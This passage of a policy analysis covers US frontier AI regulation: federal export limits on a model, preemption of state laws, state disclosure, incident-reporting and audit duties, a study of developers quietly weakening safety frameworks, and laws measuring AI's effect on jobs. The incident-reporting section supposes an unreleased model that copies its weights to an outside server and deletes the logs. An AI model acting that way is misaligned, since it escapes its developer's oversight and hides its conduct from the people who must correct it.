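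The directive left Americans free to use the models, so it was not release approval. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a company that sells access over the internet rarely knows its customers' citizenship and may have to shut out Americans too until it can check.

Export law gives the government a way to control dangerous models, but it has few of the standards and procedures that an office approving models would need. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the usual federal requirements for public rule-making and from most court review. The government therefore does not have to publish a test of how dangerous a model is, and a developer that thinks a decision is wrong has few grounds to challenge it in court. These exemptions let the government act quickly, which matters with a model like Mythos, but they would also let it punish a company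 for political reasons with very little explanation.

The directive did not permanently block either line of models. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company released Fable 5.2 for general use on 9 November and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

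Federal officials have kept up the pressure in other ways. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force set 31 December as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. They also think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, the choice is partly between approval with published rules and approval without them, which makes the case for a statute stronger than it would be if the government were otherwise leaving developers alone.

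### What an executive order can do to a state law

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how, until Mythos, the administration's main interest in frontier regulation was to stop states from regulating frontier AI. Displacing state law with federal law is called preemption. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a law that states may not regulate a subject. A federal law can also displace a state law that conflicts with it, for instance where a company could not obey both.

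On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (summarised in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband networks. These are funds not needed to build the networks themselves.

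An executive order like this one binds federal officials, who work for the president, but it cannot repeal or suspend a state statute. The Constitution makes federal laws and treaties supreme over state law, and an executive order is neither. California's frontier law took effect three weeks after the president signed the order, and New York later opened its registration portal.

The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state law, but it needs a legal ground other than the order. One is that the law burdens commerce between states. The Supreme Court made this argument harder in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Like California's ban, New York's act treats in-state and out-of-state businesses the same. Developers might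 do better to argue that compulsory safety disclosures violate their freedom of speech, but that challenge would apply only to particular clauses and would leave the rest of the act in force.

The funding condition puts pressure on states without overriding their laws, since a state can keep its statute and give up the money. However, Congress controls federal spending, so a department can attach only the conditions that Congress has allowed, and states can sue over any others. Courts also expect conditions to relate to the purpose of the money, and a condition about catastrophic risk fits poorly with a broadband programme. The pressure also weakens as the funds run out.

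A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given it. The administration needed legislation, and on 20 March 2026 the White House published nonbinding recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Floors and ceilings

Since then Congress has considered several versions of preemption. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). States would have kept most of their authority over how people use AI and over consumer products, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. Bullock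 called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

The July FRONTIER Act was narrower, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September Senate negotiators were still offering a trade, in a draft that combined a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws.

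By December, all three leading bills had dropped the override. Trahan's November revision uses what she calls "floor preemption", which leaves in place state laws that are more protective than the federal one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, likewise describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor.

New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0, which would require state-licensed examiners, shows the difference. The July clause would have blocked it as a new obligation about outside audits. Under a floor, New York could go ahead if its examiners were stricter than the federal verifiers. But courts would have to decide what "more protective" means, and that is not always obvious. A state that wanted incident reports in 24 hours where federal law allowed 72 would plainly be asking for more. A state that published reports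 which the federal government kept secret might protect the public better, or might discourage companies from being frank. (New York has avoided part of this problem by letting DIGIT accept equivalent federal incident reports.)

### One rule or fifty

In November 2025, the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. About $561 billion of the estimated saving, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that would come from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that this revenue estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

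The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. Very few of them regulate frontier developers, and New York's and California's require a handful of rich companies to produce much the same documents. Preparing a second set is a nuisance, but it can't plausibly account for much of the $600 billion.

The argument for one rule is far stronger when the rule is about release. Suppose ten states each had an approving office, and each had a 95% chance of approving a given safe model on time. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would do so is

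0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

A developer could launch only in the states that had approved its model, but a model sold over the internet is hard to keep out of one state, and a business with offices in Texas and New York wants the same model in both. So the slowest or strictest state would often decide for the whole country, and voters elsewhere would have no say. A state office would also have trouble testing for the worst risks, because some of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified and held by the federal government.

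The case for letting states experiment is that their laws have already shaped a federal bill. The July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the state laws, including the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the single-incident requirement. The bill also drops New York's requirement that a theft of model weights hurt someone before it counts as a critical safety incident. Congress could make this correction because it had state laws to work from. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California is carrying out its law, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

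Some opponents of state rules also want time to learn. The draft statute *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed federal transparency duties together with a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state laws. Congress would learn from what developers disclosed, but it would learn much less about whether audits or registration work, because no state could try them.

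The two arguments are mostly about different powers, so Congress can act on both. Release approval, if the country is to have it, should belong to the federal government, which can see the classified evidence and answer to everyone affected by a delay. Duties to disclose, report and submit to audits can exist at both levels at modest cost. The July FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports that developers file federally, so states that opted in would not need to require a second copy.

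A federal approval law would still have to explicitly address state court orders. RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York's attorney general ask a judge to stop a developer, and a federal floor that preserves every "more protective" state law might preserve that power too. A federal office could then approve a model that a state court forbids. Congress could avoid this by making the federal decision on release final and leaving the states' other rules alone, but then a weak federal regulator could approve a dangerous model and no state could intervene. States would have good reason to resist this until the federal office had the staff and track record to justify it.

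## What developers must disclose, and who decides

The laws that states have enacted for frontier developers mostly require disclosure. Those in California, New York and Illinois do not let the state block a model's release, but they require its developer to publish some documents and send others to officials. A company can comply with a loosely written disclosure law without revealing much.

### Four choices and four authors

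A transparency standard specifies what a developer must disclose, to whom and when, and who checks the disclosure. If a developer finds that its new model is unusually good at explaining how to culture a virus, it might send a confidential summary to a state office three months later. Officials could then ask questions, but a university deciding whether to give its students the model would never see the summary. The university could see a statement posted on the developer's website on release day, but unless someone checked the statement, it would have to take the developer's word for it.

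A developer can make these choices itself by writing its own standard, which is how safety frameworks began. A legislature can write a standard into a statute, an office can set one by rule, or companies, officials and outside experts can negotiate a code. Most systems combine these methods. In New York, the legislature chose the subjects and deadlines, DIGIT can add to them, and the developer decides what to promise in its framework. In the EU, the AI Act sets broad duties, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail for companies that sign it.

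The developer knows its models best and can revise its own rules quickly, but it has an interest in promising little. Legislators don't share that interest, but any specific test they put in a statute would soon be out of date. An office can keep its requirements current if it has the staff. A negotiated code can be far more detailed than a statute, but companies can decline to sign, so its drafters can't ask for much more than the companies will accept.

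The table compares the four standards. The EU column includes duties from the AI Act itself where the code builds on them.

| | New York | California | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding from January 2027 | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| Framework goes to | The public | The public | The public | AI Office |
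| After a material change | New text and a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
| Risk from internal use | Summary to DIGIT every three months | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months | Summary to the state emergency agency every three months | Part of the duty to assess risks from development |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
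| Incident report goes to | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | AI Office can test the model |

### What the documents contain

The three states list the same ten subjects for a safety framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the precautions that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the extra detail as one of the law's improvements on California's.

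A court might treat that difference as meaningful, but neither state specifies how low a threshold or how strong a precaution must be. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A framework could cover the subject just by saying that the developer will consider extra safeguards once a model can design a new pathogen unaided. The EU asks for more. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), companies that sign the code must supply frameworks that meet specified criteria for managing risk.

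Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They may report that no outside evaluators took part. A developer with $400 million in revenue doesn't count as large, so its report on a model that is very good at virology can leave out viruses entirely, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

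Developers can put all this in the system card or model card, a longer document that many already publish with a model. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which should make it easier for researchers to compare companies' claims.

A model that only the developer's own staff use needs no transparency report, because the laws count a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. The quarterly summaries to the state are meant to cover the period before release. If a company starts using a model internally in January and releases it in September, the state should hear about its risks in the spring and again in the summer, while the public hears nothing until September. A California developer can specify a different "reasonable schedule" by writing to the state, but in New York and Illinois the office has to agree to it.

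All three laws require a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk. This wording is weak because a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarise. The developer would break the law if it had promised quarterly assessments in its framework, but not if it had promised them "periodically".

Developers also decide what to redact from the documents they publish. They may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Neither New York nor California gives its office an express right to read the redacted text. DIGIT could perhaps issue a rule requiring developers to provide it, and an attorney general could demand it in a lawsuit,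 but someone would first have to suspect an improper redaction, such as an embarrassing test result labeled a trade secret.

### One incident under two laws

To illustrate the incident rules, suppose a developer has an unreleased model that its engineers use for writing code. On Monday 7 June 2027, the model tries to copy its weights to an outside server and then deletes the log entries that would have shown this. On Thursday 10 June at 3 p.m., an engineer reads a backup of the logs and sees what happened. On Friday 18 June at 10 a.m., the company's safety committee meets and formally decides that this was a critical safety incident. Suppose also that the committee is right, because the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

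New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it did. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident and does not define discovery.

| Reading of the law | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York, reasonable belief | Thursday 10 June, 3 p.m. | Sunday 13 June, 3 p.m. |
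| New York, determination | Friday 18 June, 10 a.m. | Monday 21 June, 10 a.m. |
| California, discovery when the engineer reads the logs | 10 June | 25 June |
| California, discovery when the committee decides | 18 June | 3 July |

New York's rule is most sensibly read as counting the reporting period from whichever trigger comes first. Otherwise a company could delay its report by delaying a meeting, and the reasonable-belief trigger would have no effect. But the statute joins the two triggers with only an "or", and a developer that reported on 21 June would surely argue that it had met the deadline under one of them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids this ambiguity by keeping only the reasonable-belief trigger. DIGIT could settle the point by rule before a real case arises.

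In all three states, the developer would have 24 hours to warn the authorities if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police, and not necessarily to the office that handles AI.

The report goes to DIGIT in New York and to the Office of Emergency Services in California, and it can be as short as a paragraph. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Neither asks for the logs, the cause or the remedy. A developer that later learns more "may" file an amended report but need not unless DIGIT requires one by rule.

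The public sees none of this. Each state's next yearly summary is due on 1 January 2028, 205 days after the engineer read the logs, and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. There are so few frontier developers that almost any interesting detail would identify the company, so a cautious official might publish little more than a count.

If the developer releases the same model in August, its transparency report must summarise its risk assessments, but the law does not specifically require it to mention the incident. Customers would read about the incident there only if the company chose to include it, or if omitting it would make the report misleading enough to be unlawful.

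### Who else may read a report

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists cannot get them through a records request. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such an exemption, and they said a report could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason soon after an incident, when the security flaw the model used may still be open. It is much less convincing two years later, when the developer has fixed the flaw and retired the model, but the exemption never expires. A law could make redacted reports public after a fixed period, but none of the three does.

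CalMatters (2025) notes that a report California shares with its legislature and governor may be missing passages that the company calls trade secrets.

New York's exemption is drafted slightly carelessly. It covers assessments of internal risk "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send summaries to the state is in section 1422. A judge would probably treat this as a drafting mistake, since section 1421 requires no such filing, but a requester could argue that the exemption doesn't cover the summaries.

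Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, because some of the worst risks may appear before a model reaches the public. Narayan writes that laboratories often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. Customers and outside researchers cannot see those models, so a report to one state may be the only warning any government gets.

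New York's law suits the proposal well because it lets DIGIT send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include another state. California's law allows its officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own agencies. It does not mention sharing the internal summaries. Illinois's law uses nearly the same list of recipients. New York could therefore send reports to states that have no clear power to send any back.

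California might also struggle to keep a report from New York secret. Its exemption protects reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services under California's statute, and a copy sent by DIGIT would not be submitted that way. Illinois is safer, because its exemption covers any incident report submitted to its emergency agency or attorney general. DIGIT would be wise to check with California's lawyers whether the exemption would apply before sending any reports there.

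Developers may eventually be able to follow federal reporting rules instead of state ones. DIGIT and California's emergency office can each accept an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reporting. In Illinois, a federal standard can replace the whole act, but only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. None of the federal bills is law yet, so developers have few federal standards to choose from. However, New York's law accepts a "guidance document", so a federal agency could create an equivalent standard without waiting for Congress.

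### Why Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to make developers hire an independent auditor every year.

The idea had come up before in all three states. An earlier version of California's bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly audits from 2030, with the auditor sending the attorney general a summary within 30 days. Lawmakers deleted the clause before the bill passed. New York's original act had a similar requirement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. California's deletion probably made New York's easier.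 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York replaced much of its text with California's, which by then had no audit clause.

In Illinois, a February 2025 bill had already proposed a yearly audit of each developer's safety protocol. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that lobbying against the state's 2026 act was also fierce, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it. Their absence may have been decisive, because opponents could not easily argue that audits were unworkable when two of the main companies facing them did not object. There was also less to dispute in Illinois, since California and New York had already settled most of the text.

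The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the act as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that the process works, and compares it with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms. The comparison is fair, but the Illinois audit is narrow. The auditor checks compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions. This includes whether the developer follows its own framework, but not whether the framework is any good. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor checks it only to the extent that the framework covers it.

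Within those limits, an auditor can find things that customers, journalists and rival researchers can't. For example, a framework might promise that nobody can copy a model's weights without a second employee's approval. An auditor can check this by asking for the access records, and the act entitles auditors to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under it. If the records show 40 copies but 31 approvals, and the deviation is material, the auditor must describe it and explain the reason for it. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

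The same framework will usually apply in all three states, and breaking it violates the law in each. A published finding from Illinois could therefore give the attorneys general of New York and California a case they would have had trouble discovering themselves.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The act bars either from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. It does not stop a company from hiring a more lenient firm the following year, and no state body licenses the auditors, although RAISE Act 2.0 and the FRONTIER Act would introduce licensing. Developers can also make auditors work on their premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these restrictions are reasonable for material a foreign intelligence service would want, but an auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding if the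 company disputes it.

State officials see less than the auditor does. The emergency agency and the attorney general receive the redacted report, and the same redactions apply when they exercise their right to request it. The act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the first published findings may come well after the duty begins in January 2028.

### What the published frameworks show

The best evidence so far on how developers treat their frameworks is Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026). Twelve developers have published a framework, and Zhu collected all the public versions except three that could not be found. Seven developers had at least two numbered or dated versions to compare. Zhu tracked 710 separate commitments across twelve revisions.

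Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was silent if the account did not point to it at all, and partially announced if the account identified the commitment or its general type but not what happened to it.

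Eight of the revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The share that a reader could not properly identify was

(118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 0.64.

Counting only the silent changes, the figure was 30%. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers also disclosed weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. Readers could not properly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

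Google DeepMind's framework previously set its threshold for models that speed up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The revised version refers to acceleration from "historical rates", with no number or dates. In announcing the revision, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

California requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification, but not a list of what changed. A company can therefore probably comply by announcing that it has made its safeguards more flexible and explaining why, without listing the promises it loosened. The EU code calls for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, but Zhu argues that a general description would satisfy that too.

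xAI's revision of June 2026 is harder to reconcile with the law. Zhu found 44 material changes in it, 24 of which weakened or removed commitments, and no account of any kind. California's duty to publish a justification had been in force for five months. The statute does not define "material modification", and xAI may have published a justification that the study missed, so this is not proof of a violation. It is the sort of case that an attorney general could settle with one letter.

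The share of changes that readers could not properly identify did not fall after California's law took effect. It was 60% in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend, and one of the five came from Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover.

The totals also depend on how finely a framework is divided into commitments. The 64% falls to 49% when counted by section. A model from Anthropic, one of the developers in the study, did the first round of classification, and only Zhu checked the results by hand. When other models classified a sample again, they agreed with the final classification 94% of the time on whether a change was silent, but only 76% of the time when they also had to separate announced changes from partially announced ones. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64%. Neither figure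 covers transparency reports, because Zhu left out system and model cards. How well those reports meet the laws remains largely unmeasured.

### Judged by one's own promises

Awkwardly, these laws let the developer write most of the standard that the state then holds it to. Defenders reply that the standard is enforceable, because all three states can punish a developer for breaking its own framework. That is a real improvement, since before 2026 a company that ignored its framework risked little more than bad publicity.

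A law that requires developers to keep their promises addresses broken promises but not weak ones, which it may even encourage. Suppose one developer promises 20 specific tests before each release and carries out 19, while another promises "appropriate testing" and carries out five. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though the first tested its model much more thoroughly. A lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to make its promises vaguer.

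A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by changing its framework first. Suppose the framework requires an outside test for bioweapon risk, but the testers can't start until July. The developer removes the requirement on 1 May, releases the model on 10 May, and publishes the new framework with a justification on 31 May, the last day allowed. It seems to have complied throughout, even though its website still showed the old requirement on release day.

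Vague wording also protects a company in court. An attorney general could try to prove that a model had doubled the pace of AI research since 2024, and an expert witness could estimate the increase. It would be much harder to prove that a model was "substantially accelerating" research from unspecified historical rates, and the company would have a reasonable argument whatever the evidence showed.

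A framework must still address all ten subjects, and a developer may not make misleading statements about how it follows the framework. Large customers may also prefer a supplier with firm commitments. There is a decent argument for leaving the content to developers for now, because nobody has settled on the right tests, and a legislature that picked the wrong ones would fix them in place for years. But that argument only supports letting developers choose their methods, not letting them loosen a commitment without saying so.

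Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A marked-up copy would do, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions. For one of these revisions, which the study traced, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but readers could not have properly identified two of them from the two written summaries published with it. Voluntary practice is not enough, because Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, and readers could not properly identify 58 of that revision's 86 material changes from the company's account.

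DIGIT could require a marked-up copy by rule. The EU's AI Office already receives every update from companies that signed the code and could compare the versions itself. California would need a new law. None of these steps would let a state office reject a framework in which a developer openly promises too little. Someone other than the developer would first have to set a minimum, as the EU code does for companies that sign it and the SAFE AI Act would do for the whole United States.

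## Duties to measure effects on jobs and the economy

The frontier AI laws of New York, California and Illinois deal with catastrophes. A developer could comply fully with them while its customers replaced half their staff with its models, and the office that reads its filings might never learn of it. Governments have mostly left measuring AI's effects on jobs to other bodies, usually labour agencies, and few of those bodies can make companies answer detailed questions about AI.

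### Studying, collecting and acting

An economic mandate is a duty to measure, report on or respond to AI's effects on jobs, wages, firms or growth. The weakest kind only requires an office to study these effects and produce findings, using public statistics and whatever data companies choose to share. A stronger mandate also makes it illegal for employers or developers to ignore the office's requests for data. The strongest requires or allows the government to act on the findings, for example by paying for retraining.

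A government can also respond to rising unemployment without establishing how much of it AI caused. In October 2026 Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden introduced a bill to expand unemployment insurance, partly in response to fears about AI. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with a current standard of up to 26. A translator and an oil worker who lost their jobs at that point could both get the longer benefits, and no official would have to decide whether AI had replaced either of them. But if AI mainly made it harder for graduates to find a first job, the national unemployment rate might never get near the 8.5% needed to trigger the longer benefits.

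### What New York's frontier law leaves out

The RAISE Act gives DIGIT no economic mandate. The act's definition of catastrophic risk counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage, not job loss. The text published by the New York State Assembly defines property as "tangible or intangible", so a lawyer might argue that lost earnings count. That argument would probably fail, because workers do not ordinarily own their jobs. The single-incident test would rule out the claim anyway, because replacing call-centre staff with a chatbot involves none of the conduct the act lists.

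A loss in share value does not count either, even if the launch of a new model cut the market value of software companies by $50 billion in an afternoon.

DIGIT's yearly report may cover "any developments relevant to the purposes of this article", so a willing director could probably include employment, but nothing requires it. The report goes to the governor, the legislature's leaders and its two technology committees, but not to the committees on labour. The office could try to issue a rule requiring developers to report employment data. However, the legislature's findings mention the economy only to say that AI may benefit it, so a developer told to report which jobs its customers were automating would have a good case that the rule went beyond the act's purpose.

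### Who has the duty instead

The main US government body for measuring AI's effects on jobs and the economy is the Department of Labor's AI Workforce Research Hub. The 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, told the department to lead "a sustained Federal effort" to evaluate AI's impact on the labour market. The department planned to launch the hub in January, according to its blog post *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce*. In late April an official was still promising it in "the coming months", as FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reported. The department's web page, *AI Workforce Hub*, names 41 founding partners but describes the hub in the future tense, as a laboratory that will bring together public and private data.

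The hub has no power to demand data, but its partners have committed to share it. Acting labour secretary Keith Sonderling said in August that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies. He told Axios that "the government does not have the data" and named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies that were sharing theirs (*Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026). The less famous partners may prove more useful, because their records could show hiring across thousands of firms. Workday and UKG sell software that employers use to manage staff, and Indeed and LinkedIn carry job advertisements.

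Because participation is voluntary, partners can decide which figures to send and when to stop. Anthropic is not a listed partner, although since 2025 it has published its own data on how people use its models. Sonderling has said the findings will be public, which would at least let outsiders check them.

According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), a bill from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper would require the department to set up the hub and would add questions about AI to federal surveys. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but sharing data on how they had adopted AI would remain voluntary.

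Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley want more frequent reports. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), their bill, would apply to every publicly traded company and federal agency. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, each would tell the Secretary of Labor how many people it had:

- laid off because AI replaced or automated their work
- hired because it was adopting AI
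- not replaced after they left, because AI could do the work
- begun to retrain because of AI.

The bill counts only job effects that are "substantially due" to AI, a phrase it does not define. The secretary would have 180 days to decide which private companies must also report. The department would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end, which leaves it about a month to check thousands of returns. The bill contains no penalty for an employer that does not report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), which has the same text, followed in June. Neither bill has become law.

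In New York, employers with at least 50 full-time staff must give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. Since 2025, the notice has included a question about whether automation, including AI, is a reason for the layoff. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice filed in the year after the change cited AI.

American employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, 21% of all the cuts they announced, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks such announcements. New York has about 6% of the country's population, so a proportional share would be roughly 8,500 jobs. That figure is not strictly comparable with New York's count of zero, because Challenger counts announcements and many cuts are too small to require a notice, but zero is still hard to believe. Employers have much more reason to tell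 investors that AI is saving them money than to tell a labour department that AI is why people are losing their jobs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, blames the lack of guidance on which cuts count as AI-related.

Connecticut added a similar question to layoff notices in October. California will do the same in July 2027 under a law that also requires its employment department to publish quarterly totals and study AI's effects on hiring. Governor Newsom signed the law in September as part of the package described in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

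New York's legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require a much longer questionnaire. The bill cleared the state Senate on 4 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). It would cover publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. Each would report yearly to the state's Department of Labor on staff displaced or hired because of AI, changes in hours, and posts it had decided not to refill. The department would publish totals by industry, region and size of business. Governor Hochul had not signed the bill by 27 August, when its sponsors and several unions urged her to, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The Business Council of New York State opposes the bill and calls the report "intensive"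 in its *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*.

Unlike the Warner–Hawley bill, this one has a penalty. An employer would get 90 days to comply after a notice of violation and could then owe up to $500 a day, according to 林 (2026), in *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規*. A business that ignored a notice for a full year would owe at most

(365 − 90) × $500 = $137,500.

That is enough to make a firm of 60 people fill in the form, but a large bank would hardly notice it. The first reports, covering 2026, would be due on 1 March 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. If Hochul signed the bill in late December, employers would have about two months to reconstruct a year of data that most of them had not recorded.

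The British government announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to monitor AI's effects on employment and advise ministers. Like AISI, the unit has no statute of its own and cannot compel employers or developers to provide information, so it must rely on data that other bodies collect. The Office for National Statistics, for example, can compel businesses to answer some of its surveys. Employers planning 20 or more redundancies at one site must also notify the government in advance. The notification form has long listed new technology, plant or machinery as a possible reason, but this option does not distinguish AI from other technology or machinery.

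| Body or measure | Strength | What it can demand, and from whom | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce Research Hub (US) | Study | Nothing; partners share data by agreement | Partners named |
| Warner–Hawley bill (US) | Collect, without a penalty | Quarterly counts from public companies, federal agencies and some private firms | Before Congress |
| Layoff notice (New York) | Collect | Whether automation is a reason, from employers planning mass layoffs | In force |
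| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Collect | Yearly estimates from public companies and firms with more than 50 staff | Passed; unsigned in late August |
| AI and the Future of Work Unit (UK) | Study | Nothing | Announced in January |

None of the five obliges a government to do anything about what it learns.

### Two hundred lost posts

Even an honest employer may not know what to write on these forms. For example, a company that answers customer calls for other businesses might have 500 staff at one site in New York. In a single quarter, it might start using AI to handle calls, lose its largest client and cut 200 jobs.

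A company that cuts 200 of the 500 jobs at a New York site must file a layoff notice, because the state requires one when a layoff affects at least 25 people and at least 33% of the site's staff. If the site had 1,000 staff, the company could cut 200 jobs without filing, because 20% is below that share and the state's alternative threshold is 250 people. A company that files either cites automation on the notice or doesn't, so a tally of the notices would attribute all 200 job losses to AI or none of them.

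Under the Warner–Hawley bill, the company would have to state how many of the 200 dismissals were due to AI. A manager who blamed the lost client could enter zero, while one who thought the company would have kept half the staff without AI could enter 100. The New York bill has a looser test. According to the National Law Review, it calls for estimates of staff displaced "in whole or in part" because of the employer's use of AI. If AI played some part in every dismissal, the company would report all 200.

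A researcher would leave the company's opinion aside and look at similar firms. Suppose there are enough of them to sort into four groups, with these average cuts in staff over the same quarter:

| | Kept its clients | Lost a large client |
|---|---|---|
| Did not adopt AI | 0% | 24% |
| Adopted AI | 6% | 40% |

Firms that lost a client without adopting AI cut 24% of their staff, which for a company of 500 is 120 posts. The estimated effect of AI on the company in the example is therefore

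200 − 120 = 80 posts.

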